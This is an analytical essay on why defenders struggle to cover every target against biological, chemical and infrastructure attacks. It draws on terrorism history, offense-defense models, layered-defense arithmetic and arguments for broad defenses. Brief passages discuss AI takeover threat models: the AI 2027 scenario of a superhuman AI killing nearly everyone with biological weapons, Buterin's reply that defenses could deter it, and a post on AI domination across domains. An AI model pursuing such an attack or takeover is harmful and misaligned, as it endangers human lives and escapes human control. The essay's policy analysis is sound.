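# The Defender's Coverage Problem in Biological, Chemical and Infrastructure Attacks

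## What the coverage problem is and how the three threats differ

The coverage problem is that a defender has to protect every target against every kind of attack at all times, while an attacker can choose one target, one method and one moment. In its simplest form, the argument is that no defense stops every attempt, so a determined attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. By this reasoning, if one success is enough for a catastrophe, defense can only postpone it. The argument matters most for biological attacks, chemical attacks, and attacks on infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, where a single success could hurt a great many people.

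### Where the slogan comes from

The best-known wording of the coverage problem comes from the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), a paramilitary organization that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. On October 12, 1984, the IRA bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, England, where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and most of her cabinet were staying for their party's annual conference. The bomb killed five people, but Thatcher escaped unhurt. The IRA claimed responsibility the same day, conceded that it had been unlucky, and added, "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always" (quoted in McIntyre, 2024, *The Iron Lady and the IRA*). The republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2016) prints the same words, though some other versions read "we have only to be lucky once."

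The 1984 IRA bombing in Brighton illustrates the coverage problem. According to *IRA bomb kills 3 at Brighton* (Riddell, Brown and Wood, 1984), the local chief constable, Roger Birch, admitted that the bombers had found a gap in his precautions. His planners had concentrated on protests by striking coal miners, which seemed likelier than a bombing. Birch called total security at conference hotels impossible in a democratic society, and the home secretary, Leon Brittan, said of such security, "You could not run a conference like that." The police divided limited resources according to what seemed probable, and the bombers exploited a gap that this left. Closing every gap would have defeated the purpose of holding the conference.

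The bombing also made later defense more expensive. When the party returned to Brighton in 1988, more than 1,500 police officers guarded the town, and the IRA announced its "great delight" at the hysteria and expense, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thatcher, IRA Trade Barbs as Tories Meet in Brighton*.

Computer security specialists make a version of the same argument. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that an attacker can use any software flaw the defender has not found and fixed, while the defender must work to find every flaw. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) lists the need for only one success among nine arguments that offense has the advantage in cyber conflict. Intruders can repeat their campaigns until one works, and a failure does them little harm unless it exposes their tools or techniques.

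Lohn also qualifies the claim. Within any one campaign, the attacker has to get past all the defenses, which is the starting point for models of layered defense. Delaying the attacker can be enough if the attack has to succeed before a crisis ends. And an intruder who wants to stay inside a network may have to succeed again after each expulsion.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose attackers make N attempts, each independent of the others and each with the same probability s of success. One attempt fails with probability 1 − s, and all N fail with probability (1 − s)^N. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

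P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − s)^N

A defense that stops 99% of attempts (s = 1%) is very good by most standards, but over 100 attempts (N = 100) it has a 63% chance of letting at least one through. To reduce that chance to 1%, the defender needs s of about 0.01%, a failure rate a hundred times lower.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
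| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

When the total probability of a successful attack is small, it is approximately N times s. If attackers make ten times as many attempts, the defender must therefore cut the success rate to a tenth to keep the total the same. Lohn makes the same point about AI in cyber conflict. If AI lets attackers launch more attacks in the same period, defenders must lower each attack's chance of success to keep the rate of intrusion from rising.

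The formula's weak point is its assumption of independence. Lohn offers a thought experiment in which a strong defensive AI finds and fixes a million weaknesses while a weaker offensive AI finds a thousand. If both draw at random from the same pool, the attacker needs only one weakness that the defender missed. With 99.9% of the pool fixed, the chance that at least one of the attacker's thousand is still open is again about 63%. But if the stronger system finds everything the weaker one finds, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. The outcome therefore depends on how much the two searches overlap as well as how many weaknesses each finds, and for most real threats nobody knows the overlap.

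Attempts also affect one another. A failure may teach the attacker something, which raises s on the next attempt. It may also expose the attacker, and Lohn notes that discovered attacks help defenders trace the source and disrupt it. An attacker who has a 1% chance of success at each attempt and is never caught is certain to succeed eventually, given unlimited tries. If each failed attempt carries a 10% chance of stopping the attacker for good, the chance of ever succeeding drops to about 9%. The slogan holds in full only for attackers who can keep trying after they fail, and someone who plans mass murder may not get many tries.

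### Preventing a success and limiting the harm

The phrase "lucky once" conflates preventing any attack from succeeding with limiting the harm once one has succeeded. A defender can do one of these well and the other badly. The formula covers only prevention. It gives the probability that at least one attack succeeds, but not whether five people die or five million.

The Brighton bombing shows the difference. The attack succeeded as an operation, since the bomb reached the hotel and went off. Firefighters told the *Financial Times* (Riddell and colleagues) that the hotel's strong construction had prevented a worse disaster, and the conference resumed that morning. The police had failed to prevent the attack, but solid masonry and an orderly chain of government limited the consequences, although nobody had designed either against this bomb.

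The slogan fits some attackers' aims much better than others. The IRA wanted to kill one particular person. A single success would fully achieve that aim, and limiting the harm afterward would do little to change the outcome. An attacker who wants to kill a large population or bring down a society needs the harm to grow well past the point of attack. Each stage of that growth gives the defender another chance to limit it, and by then the defender no longer has to guess where and when the attack will come. The defender still has to notice the harm and act in time, and how hard that is depends on the physical character of the threat.

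### How the three threats differ

A contagious pathogen multiplies after release. Its growth depends on the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An outbreak tends to grow when this number is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. At a reproduction number of 2, one case leads to 2 new ones, then 4, then 8, and the tenth round of transmission alone produces 1,024. At 0.8, a single case leads on average to a total of 5 infections, including the original. Immunity, masks, isolation and ordinary caution all lower the reproduction number, so it is not a fixed property of the pathogen.

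Because of this growth, the size of the initial release matters less than one might expect. If the reproduction number is 2, an outbreak that starts with 100 infected people instead of 1,000 is only a little more than three rounds of transmission behind. Partly stopping a release therefore does little more than delay the outbreak, unless someone uses the delay to bring the reproduction number below 1. Of the three threats, only a contagious agent can turn an attack in one city into an emergency in every country, so a defender may have to contain a release that another defender failed to stop.

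Unlike a pathogen, a toxic chemical cannot make more of itself, so the amount released sets an upper bound on the harm. The cloud also thins as it spreads, so distance and time both protect people. If a cloud doubles its radius in every direction, it fills eight times the volume at one-eighth of the average concentration, though real clouds stay near the ground and follow the wind, so the true figures vary a good deal. The worst exposures can come within minutes, before any outside help arrives, so protection for the people nearest the release has to be in place beforehand or work almost immediately.

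Damage to infrastructure spreads because services depend on one another. Water pumps, hospitals, telephone networks and fuel stations all need electricity, and power companies in turn need communications and fuel. Damage can also spread within a single network through a cascading failure, in which the loss of one component overloads others and they fail too. The harm lasts until service is repaired, so it depends on how many people lose service and for how long. The length of the outage is often what causes deaths. A hospital with a backup generator can keep running through a short blackout, but it is in serious trouble once the fuel runs out. A defender who cannot prevent an outage may therefore still be able to reduce the harm by shortening it.

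Some biological agents, such as the spore-forming bacterium that causes anthrax, are not contagious in the way others are. People who inhale anthrax spores can become gravely ill, but they do not pass the inhaled disease on to others, so the reproduction number is effectively zero. The release itself determines how many people are exposed, and the airborne spores dilute with distance, much as a chemical does. Unlike with a chemical, symptoms usually take days to appear, so there is time for antibiotics to save people who have already inhaled the spores. Biological attacks therefore pose two quite different problems for the defender. Anthrax requires finding and treating a fixed group of people while antibiotics can still save them, whereas a contagious agent keeps infecting more people until somebody stops the transmission.

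### Terms of the dispute and the three positions

Much of the disagreement about coverage is about the offense-defense balance, which is the cost of mounting an attack compared with the cost of protecting against it, for a given attacker, target and aim. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance rather than "the" balance, because it changes with the objective, the form of conflict and the parties. People often express the balance as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1.

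That ratio can change as spending grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a defender who builds a wall along a border. Half a wall is nearly useless because the attacker can walk around it, so paying for the second half far more than doubles the protection. In their simple models of ground invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, rising investment on both sides first favors the attacker, who exploits the gaps, and later favors the defender, once the gaps are filled. On this account, the coverage problem is a problem of partial coverage. But a border has a finite length, and much of the dispute between the two sides is over whether the list of possible pathogens, poisons and targets is also finite, or whether a defender can find measures that work regardless of what is on the list.

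Lohn points out that people use "offense-defense balance" to refer to the extent of damage, the stability of relations between rivals, and the inconvenience of staying safe, as well as cost. A defender can do badly on one of these measures and well on another, for example by spending many times more than the attacker but suffering very little damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a shift toward defense as making harms both less likely and less severe, which in practice are separate achievements. It also cites one study that suggests offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

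The tail of a casualty distribution is its rare, very large outcomes. Most attacks kill few people or none, and a handful of extreme events may account for a large share of all deaths. A cap is a limit on the harm one successful attack can do. The quantity of the chemical sets a natural cap on the harm from a chemical release. The harm from a contagious pathogen has no comparable cap short of the whole susceptible population, unless people impose one by holding the reproduction number below 1. A capped attack can still be terrible, but it cannot reach the far end of the tail, so a cap lowers the expected number of deaths even if attacks succeed as often as before.

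Three positions follow, and they differ mainly over which quantity a defender can realistically change. Those who think attackers hold the advantage doubt that any defender can push the success rate low enough across so many targets and methods, particularly as the means of attack get cheaper. Advocates of broad defense reply that defenders don't have to cover threats one by one, because a broad defense acts on something that many agents or attacks share. Clean indoor air, for example, protects against any germ that travels through the air. A broad defense can also reduce the harm from attacks that no one foresaw. Advocates of prevention give priority to reducing the number of attempts by having fewer people with the means and the will to attack, since defenders don't have to stop or respond to an attack that nobody launches.

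## The case that attackers hold the advantage

Much of the recent case for the attackers' advantage comes from biology. *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, which Aveggio, Patel, Nevo and Webster published for the RAND Corporation in August 2025, identifies five broad asymmetries between people who would use a pathogen as a weapon and people who would have to stop them. Four favor the attacker, and only access to resources favors the defender. According to Turner's summary, *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), the paper concludes that offense currently has a distinct advantage.

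### Five asymmetries in biology

Speed is the most intuitive of the five. A released pathogen multiplies by itself, while people have to discover, test, approve, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. If the reproduction number stays at 2 and each round of transmission takes five days, one infection leads to about a million new ones in the twentieth round, 100 days later. The first COVID-19 vaccines, which broke records for speed, took most of a year. In practice people grow cautious and the reproduction number falls, but perhaps only after a great many have died.

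In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, argues that defenders against biological attacks struggle to respond fast enough. Biological agents spread on their own, while detection, vaccination and treatment require organizing large numbers of people very quickly. He supports early-warning systems, air disinfection, better protective equipment and faster vaccines, but thinks "our expectations on the defensive side should be limited." For now, he expects safeguards that prevent attacks to be the main line of defense, though he allows that future technology could shift the balance.

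Defense also costs far more than attack. Turner estimates that synthesizing a pathogen costs perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccine doses, stockpiles and response staff cost billions and must be funded indefinitely. RAND (2024) had already described an economic imbalance between offense and defense in biotechnology. In an extreme case from conventional terrorism, the 1993 World Trade Center bomb cost $400 and did $550 million in damage, according to figures cited in Sandler's *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (2003).

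These comparisons overstate the gap somewhat. Synthesizing a pathogen is only one step of an attack, and the defender's billions also protect against natural disease. The $550 million is the damage from the bomb, not the cost of guarding the building. A government can also spend thousands of times more than a terrorist group, so a lopsided ratio matters mainly when adequate protection costs more than the government can or will pay.

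The number of possible threats could make defense very expensive. Turner counts more than 1,500 known human pathogens, besides the variants that someone might engineer, perhaps with AI's help. An attacker picks one agent, place and day, while a defender who relied on a separate vaccine for each pathogen would need more than 1,500 vaccines, most of which don't exist, and would still have none for a new variant. Many of those pathogens spread poorly or cause mild illness, so the list of agents that could kill millions is much shorter. But nobody can complete that list, because it would have to include variants that don't exist yet.

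Attackers can also try again after an experiment fails or the police break up a plot, whereas a single failure by the defender could mean a global catastrophe. Sandler's history of the September 11 attacks shows how this can happen over years. In 1986 hijackers seized an airliner in Karachi, Pakistan, intending to crash it into an Israeli city, but commandos stormed it on the ground. In 1994 members of Algeria's Armed Islamic Group hijacked a flight that they meant to crash into a crowded part of Paris, but French commandos killed all four hijackers during a stopover in Marseille. In 2001 al-Qaeda succeeded with the same basic idea and killed almost 3,000 people.

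The men who died in Marseille never got a second try, however, and another group made the idea work. In this case, would-be attackers could tolerate failure collectively, and how much they could tolerate depended on how many groups were trying. The failed plots also gave defenders a warning, and Sandler finds it "rather incomprehensible" that the authorities had dismissed the danger. Defenders often have less to learn from. People usually make a technology safer by releasing early versions and studying what goes wrong, but The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* points out that this hardly works when the first failure could be a catastrophe.

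Defenders have better access to tools and knowledge. Governments, universities and drug companies have money, laboratories and open scientific exchange, while attackers have to work in secret. Turner warns that this lead could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and spreads. Advantages are more evenly divided in computer security, where Lohn lists nine asymmetries that favor defenders, including their control over the digital environment and their ability to observe their own networks. Defenders have fewer such advantages in biology. They can't redesign the human lung, for example, although building owners can change the air people breathe.

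### Infrastructure and the many-domains argument

The argument also applies to power grids and water systems, though for different reasons, since an outage doesn't reproduce itself the way an infection does. Operators have to protect many components and can often patch their control systems only slowly, while an intruder needs only one way in. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, describes this as a long-standing structural advantage for attackers in cyberspace.

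CNAS also judges that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, but argues that this might not last. If the best AI becomes more expensive to run, a wealthy attacker can spend heavily on one valuable target while the defender struggles to protect everything. Amodei is more hopeful about cyber defense than about biology. He sees at least some chance that it can keep up with attacks if people invest in it properly, and he considers cyberattacks much less likely to kill on the scale of a biological attack.

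A defender who has to protect several domains at once is worse off than one who has to protect only one of them. The Existential Risks Observatory's *AI Offense-Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025) calls this the "single domain theorem." If attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for their purpose, the whole defense fails, however good it is elsewhere. The post is about AI systems taking over the world, but the reasoning applies to human attackers too. It shows a limit of layered defense, because even if an attack has to pass every layer within a domain, the attacker can choose which domain to attack.

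Suppose defenses have a 99% chance of holding against a chemical attack, 99% against an infrastructure attack and 60% against a biological attack. If attackers try all three and the outcomes are independent, the chance that every defense holds is about 59%. Raising both 99% figures to 99.9% increases that chance only to about 60%, so nearly all the benefit of further spending would come from strengthening the biological defenses.

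Calling this a "theorem" overstates it, because the conclusion depends nearly entirely on the condition that the attacker finds a domain where one victory is enough. Many domains don't meet that condition. A country could survive several chemical attacks, for example. According to the post, an extremely deadly biological weapon might plausibly meet it.

### Why an adversary is worse than chance

Unlike a storm, an attacker may look for the weakest point, so protecting one target can move the attack to another.

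Suppose a disaster would kill 100 people in whichever of two towns it struck. The defender has 60 units of protection, and each unit saves one life if its town is struck. A storm has a 75% chance of hitting the coastal town and a 25% chance of hitting the inland town. An attacker can see the defenses and strikes the town where more people would die.

| Units on the coast and inland | Expected deaths from the storm | Deaths from the attack |
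|---|---|---|
| 60 and 0 | 55 | 100 |
| 45 and 15 | 62.5 | 85 |
| 30 and 30 | 70 | 70 |

Putting everything on the coast is the defender's best choice against the storm but the worst of these choices against the attacker, where an even split is best. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, derive the general pattern for cases where protection reduces harm in proportion to spending. The defender should concentrate resources on the sites where money does the most good if the threat is chance, but spread them to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is an adversary. They add that the common practice of dividing money in proportion matches neither solution. In the example, the middle row divides the units in proportion to the storm's odds and is not the best choice against either threat.

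Powell's (2007) *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* starts from a similar problem, in which money spent on one site does not protect any other. It then adds three realistic complications. The defender may not know which targets the terrorists prefer. Some threats are partly natural, as when a health system has to prepare for both bioterrorism and new diseases. The defender may also be able to spend on border defense, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed.

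Spending that protects every site at once can save more lives than dividing the same budget among sites. Suppose each unit of intelligence work would save an average of 0.6 lives in whichever town the attacker chose. Spending all 60 units on it leaves 64 expected deaths, compared with 70 from an even split between the towns. With two equal targets, a shared measure is better than an even split if each unit does more than half as much good at the attacked site as a unit of local protection would. With 100 equal targets, the threshold falls to one-hundredth. Having many targets is therefore a strong argument against guarding each one separately, but not much of a reason to doubt defense in general.

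Defenders are also at a disadvantage because they have to move first. Powell's *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007) examines a defender who knows better than the attacker which sites are vulnerable. Spending heavily on a very vulnerable site reduces the damage from an attack there, but it may also reveal the vulnerability and attract the attack.

When the targets belong to different governments, each government may protect itself in ways that leave the others worse off. Sandler illustrates this with two countries that face the same terrorist group. Extra protection gives the country that buys it a benefit of 6 but causes each country a loss of 4. The buyer's loss comes from paying for the protection and from the greater risk to its citizens abroad, while its neighbor's comes from attacks that move across the border. If only one country buys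 protection, it gains 2 and the other loses 4. If both do, each loses 2, although they would have broken even if neither had. Both still buy it, because each is better off buying whether or not the other does.

Sandler notes that the result can reverse when one country's precautions also protect foreigners or stop an attack altogether. Diverting a release to a neighbor also benefits a country less when the pathogen is contagious, because the outbreak may spread back a few weeks later.

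### What happened after airports installed metal detectors

Airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors in January 1973 in response to a series of hijackings. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to study what followed. They tracked how different types of attack rose and fell in relation to one another, and tested whether each type shifted after a new policy began. After the detectors were installed, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats decreased, while kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations increased.

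Enders argues in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that terrorist groups, like businesses, have limited resources. When one kind of attack starts to require more of them, the groups switch to similar kinds. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) describes such a switch. Stronger security at US embassies in the 1970s and 1980s led to fewer attacks on embassy grounds and more attacks on American diplomats elsewhere.

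A 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five studies of airport security. Tighter security led to 6.25 fewer hijackings per unit of time and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, according to *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings*, an assessment by the US Department of Justice's CrimeSolutions. The combined change was not statistically significant.

The lack of a significant change in the total number of attacks could mean that attackers replaced every hijacking the detectors prevented, or that the total rose or fell by an amount the data couldn't detect. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they are largely repeated analyses of the same events. A count of incidents is also a poor measure of harm. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that terrorists mainly switched to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings did in the 1970s, so the detectors may have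 increased casualties even if the total number of attacks stayed the same. Hijackings also rose again for a time from 1978, after some hijackers had found ways around the detectors.

Later research suggests that substitution is less automatic. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, followed terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors were introduced. They found both displacement, in which attacks move elsewhere, and diffusion of benefits, in which attacks outside the new measure's coverage also decline. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, examined security measures in the United States after September 11, 2001. If attackers always move to another target, attacks on American targets abroad should have increased as targets at home became harder to hit, but the data didn't support that prediction.

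The evidence fits Enders's explanation better than the claim that attackers can always switch to another attack. A group can substitute only if there is a similar attack that it is able and willing to carry out. A group that wants hostages can take them in several ways, but one that wants to start a pandemic has far fewer alternatives because most other weapons wouldn't cause one.

### How much of the case concerns the size of the harm

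Defenders regularly failed to prevent terrorist attacks before September 11, 2001. State Department figures reproduced by Sandler list 426 transnational attacks in 2000 alone, which killed 405 people, fewer than one per attack. Before September 11, only 14 transnational attacks had killed more than 100 people, and none had killed more than 500. In nearly every case, the harm stayed far below a national catastrophe.

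Most of the argument for the attackers' advantage is about prevention. Because attackers can tolerate failure, somebody will eventually succeed, and because there are many domains to defend, that success may come where the defense is weakest. Neither advantage determines how many people a successful attack will kill. The long list of pathogens mainly makes prevention harder, but it also makes harm harder to limit if each agent needs its own vaccine or drug. Cost affects both prevention and limiting harm, since a government has to pay for guards before an attack and for treatment afterward.

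Substitution can even work in the defender's favor. If good defenses persuade a group to use explosives instead of a contagious pathogen, the group may still kill people, but the defender has prevented the worst outcome, a pandemic.

Speed affects the size of the harm most directly, but it is a full advantage only in attacks with contagious agents. A toxic cloud can't contain more poison than the attacker released. Damage to a power grid can spread quickly, but engineers can design the grid to limit how far it spreads. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, recommends this approach for critical infrastructure to limit the damage no matter how sophisticated the attack is.

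For a contagious pathogen, the attacker's advantage depends heavily on how long the defender takes to respond. If new infections double every five days, a defender who brings the reproduction number below 1 on day 30 instead of day 60 faces an outbreak about one sixty-fourth the size.

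## The case that broad defenses scale

The main reply to the coverage problem is that attacks can vary without limit but must all pass through a few shared steps. A defender who blocks one of those steps doesn't need to know which attack is coming.

Preparing a vaccine or drug for each listed pathogen works fairly well against natural disease, but a determined attacker can use an unlisted one or alter a listed one until the stockpiled drug no longer works. Most lists would probably have left out mirror bacteria, for example. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and they might be able to infect people, animals and plants.

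### Steps that attacks share

A pathogen has to enter the body to harm someone, and it has only a few ways in. The lungs are the hardest to guard, because people can treat their water, cook their food and wash their hands, but they can't stop breathing. Wealthy countries have largely ended waterborne epidemics but still have respiratory pandemics. A filter that removes particles from the air should therefore protect against airborne pathogens in general, including ones that don't exist yet.

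A contagious pathogen also has to infect and sicken a great many people before it can cause a catastrophe, and both the infections and the illness leave evidence. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, can in principle reveal a pathogen that nobody has seen before, but only if somebody looks in time. HIV spread for decades before doctors discovered it in the 1980s, partly because people usually stay well for years after infection. An airborne disease with a similar delay could reach most of the world before anyone understood the danger.

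The same reasoning applies to chemical and infrastructure attacks. A toxic gas has to reach someone's lungs, eyes or skin, so a well-sealed room gives some protection against many gases. A hospital's backup generator works whether a storm, a saboteur or a hacker cut the power.

Some threats don't need a step that others do, such as spreading from person to person. Mirror bacteria, for example, might survive in soil and dust, so people could catch them without meeting anyone who was sick. Keeping people apart would then do much less good, though filtered air would still help.

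Attackers also have to complete several steps before they can release or damage anything. In a study of nuclear terrorism, Michael Levi reversed the IRA's line, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institution. Terrorists would have to obtain nuclear material, move it across borders and detonate it, so defenders would need to stop them at only one of those stages.

Small improvements at each stage add up. A plot with five stages and a 90% chance of passing each one has a 59% chance of passing them all. If defenders lower each chance to 80%, the plot's overall chance falls to 33%. A review of Levi's work published by the Arms Control Association makes the related point that weak layers can form a strong defense if someone plans them as a system. Nuclear plots suit this argument unusually well because weapons-grade material is scarce and governments guard it. Biological and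 chemical plots seldom have a comparable bottleneck.

### Buterin's case for accelerating defense

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, argues that people should speed up the development of technologies that make them harder to harm. He calls this "defensive acceleration," or d/acc. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) presents four categories of such technology. Two of them are large-scale physical protection, such as fortifications and resilient communications, and biodefense, which includes vaccine platforms (production methods that manufacturers can adapt to different pathogens).

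Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025) applies the idea to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of the scenario's endings, a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons that spread quietly. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. He argues that a world that can cure aging by 2029, as the scenario supposes, should also be able to install filters, lamps and sensors in its buildings.

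Buterin estimates that several measures together could cut the reproduction number of airborne diseases by a factor of perhaps 10 to 20. Better air would reduce transmission fourfold, telling infected people immediately that they need to quarantine would reduce it threefold, and strengthening the immune defenses of the airways would reduce it by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He offers these figures as rough illustrations and doesn't derive them.

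He concludes that this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. For measles, that is true only near the top of his range. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold cut brings that number down to 1 or less, but a tenfold cut leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8, so the outbreak keeps growing.

The estimate also depends on nearly complete coverage. If only half of transmission happens in places with better air, the fourfold reduction shrinks to 1.6-fold. If only half of infected people quarantine, the threefold reduction shrinks to 1.5-fold. The combined reduction is then 3.6-fold instead of 18-fold, which would still stop a virus with a reproduction number of 3 but would fall far short of stopping measles.

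Some broad defenses depend less on people's behavior. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity*, a forum post by someone who has worked on far-UVC, argues for technologies that people can install and mostly forget about. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light that can kill germs in the air of occupied rooms. Because it works even if nobody has noticed an outbreak, it could in theory end one that nobody ever learns about. The post also lists several objections to its own argument, including that no physical law prevents people from developing a vaccine within a day and that some vaccines might protect against a whole family of viruses. For such reasons, its author would shift only a little money toward broad defenses. One commenter found this surprising, since vaccines and drugs already seem to receive far more money than all passive measures combined.

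Buterin wants defenses that would give a superhuman AI's biological attack a high probability of failing at least in part, though he doesn't expect humanity to come through such a war unharmed. An AI that already held a powerful position would then have a strong reason not to attack. The same risk of failure could deter a government or an organized group with something to lose, but it is less likely to deter someone who expects to die in the attack or would be satisfied with a partial success.

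### How layers multiply

Buterin's estimate works by multiplying the effects of separate measures. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, uses the same kind of multiplication to model cyberattacks on a target with layered defense. The model, which first appeared in April 2025, has n layers, each of which fails with probability p, and attackers who make N attempts. An attempt succeeds only if every layer fails. If the layers and the attempts are all independent, the chance L of at least one breach is

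L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

This is the earlier formula for repeated attempts, with p^n in place of s. The substitution matters because p^n shrinks very quickly as n grows.

Lohn's example starts with poor defensive layers that each fail 43% of the time. Ten of them together let through about one attack in 4,600, so five attacks have about a 0.1% chance of causing a breach. If attackers make a million times as many attempts, the defender needs about 17 more layers to keep the risk that low.

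| Layers, each failing 43% of the time | 5 attacks | 5,000 attacks | 5 million attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 0.02% | 21% |
| 27 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.06% |

Each extra layer divides the attacker's chance of success by about 2.3. To offset ten times as many attacks, the defender has to cut the success rate to a tenth, which takes only about three more layers.

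In this model, a layer also fails if it is irrelevant to the attack. A smallpox vaccine always fails against a coronavirus, so its p is 1, and a hundred more vaccines against the wrong diseases would add no protection. A broad defense is valuable because it is relevant to nearly every attack and so can add protection.

Giving every layer the same failure rate is a cautious assumption. Two layers that each fail 43% of the time let through 18% of attacks. If one fails 20% of the time and the other 66%, the average is still 43%, but only 13% of attacks get through.

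Lohn also models layers that only slow an intruder down, giving the defender time to detect the attack. If detection takes as long on average as passing one layer, the intruder has a 37% chance of passing each layer unnoticed, and about twenty layers are enough to hold off millions of attacks. If both sides speed up equally, the only change is that attackers can make more attempts. If only the intruder becomes twice as fast, the defender needs twice as many layers. The result is therefore less reassuring than the table suggests for a contagious pathogen, whose speed is the attacker's clearest advantage.

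### Attackers who learn from failure

Both models assume that attackers learn nothing from their failures. Lohn then considers the opposite extreme, in which each layer stops the first attempt but the attacker can always defeat it afterward. In that case, n layers fall after only 2n attempts, so an attacker needs 20 attempts to defeat ten layers.

In a less extreme version, the attacker may need many tries to break a layer, but the layer then stays broken for that attacker. With n layers that each fail with probability p, the attacker makes n(1 − p)/p failed attempts on average before breaking them all. For ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, that is about 13. An attacker who learned nothing would need about 4,600 attempts on average to get past the same ten layers, so learning removes nearly all the benefit of multiplying failure rates.

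The defender can recover that benefit by detecting attackers, since each attempt is another chance to catch them. If the defender has a probability d of noticing any one attempt, an attacker's chance of breaking every layer unnoticed is

(1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p)

In Lohn's example, a defense has 15 layers. Each layer takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. An attacker has about a one in 2 million chance of getting through undetected. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance of any breach is less than 5%. Doubling the number of layers, the attempts needed to break each one, or the detection rate would reduce that chance to about one in 100 million.

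The result is just as sensitive to a drop in detection. If the chance of detection were 1% per attempt instead of 5%, about 6% of the attackers would get through, causing thousands of breaches. Layers without good detection therefore only delay an attacker who learns.

Lohn's model assumes that attackers don't share what they learn. This is doubtful for terrorism, since al-Qaeda succeeded in 2001 with an idea that other groups had failed to carry out. The model also assumes that the defender repairs every broken layer after discovering an attack, which is reasonable for passwords and software but harder to imagine for a hospital system or a city's water pipes. But Lohn also leaves out an advantage for defenders, that fixing a flaw after one attack stops everyone else who had found it.

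### When more spending on both sides favors defense

Better tools usually help both attackers and defenders, so it matters why the balance eventually shifts toward the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models.

Their software model is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a system has F undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them, while the defender finds and fixes D, and the two searches are independent. On average, the number of flaws that the attacker can exploit is

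A × (F − D) / F

Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides put in equal effort. When each side has found two, the attacker can use an average of 1.6 flaws. That number rises to 2.5 when each has found five, falls back to 1.6 when each has found eight, and reaches zero when each has found all ten. An attacker who puts in twice the defender's effort can use five flaws, rather than 2.5, when the defender has found five, but still has none to use once the defender has found all ten.

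Their model of a ground invasion works similarly. When armies are small, an attacker can concentrate forces at a few weak points and break through. As both armies grow, the defender eventually has about as many troops as can usefully fight at every point along the front, and the weak points disappear. In 1940 France had fortified only part of its eastern border, and Germany exploited the gap along the border with Belgium. Cost seems to have been a significant reason France didn't extend the fortifications, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think a war with twice the resources on each side might have gone notably better for the defense.

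They identify four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. First, fully protecting any one point must defeat an attack there. Second, the defender must be able to afford full protection of every point. Third, if the defender spends less than that, the attacker must be able to find gaps. Fourth, the overall attack must succeed at least partly if it gets through at any point, and fail otherwise.

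Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting. On average, one missile gets through if ten come in, and ten get through if a hundred come in. More missiles get through in the larger attack even though the defender has matched the attacker's spending. Firing more interceptors at each missile would help, but the ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them, partly because they would interfere with one another.

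The software model also assumes a finite number of flaws and that nobody adds new ones during the contest, but real programmers add flaws all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that in the long run defenders have to find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

The paper leaves attacks with pathogens and many forms of terrorism to future work, so extending its result to those cases requires further argument. If the points to defend are individual pathogens, the second condition fails, because attackers can keep creating new variants. If the points are routes into the body, there are only a few, and covering them all is at least conceivable. The shared-steps argument matters so much to advocates of broad defense because it replaces an endless list of threats with a short list of points to defend.

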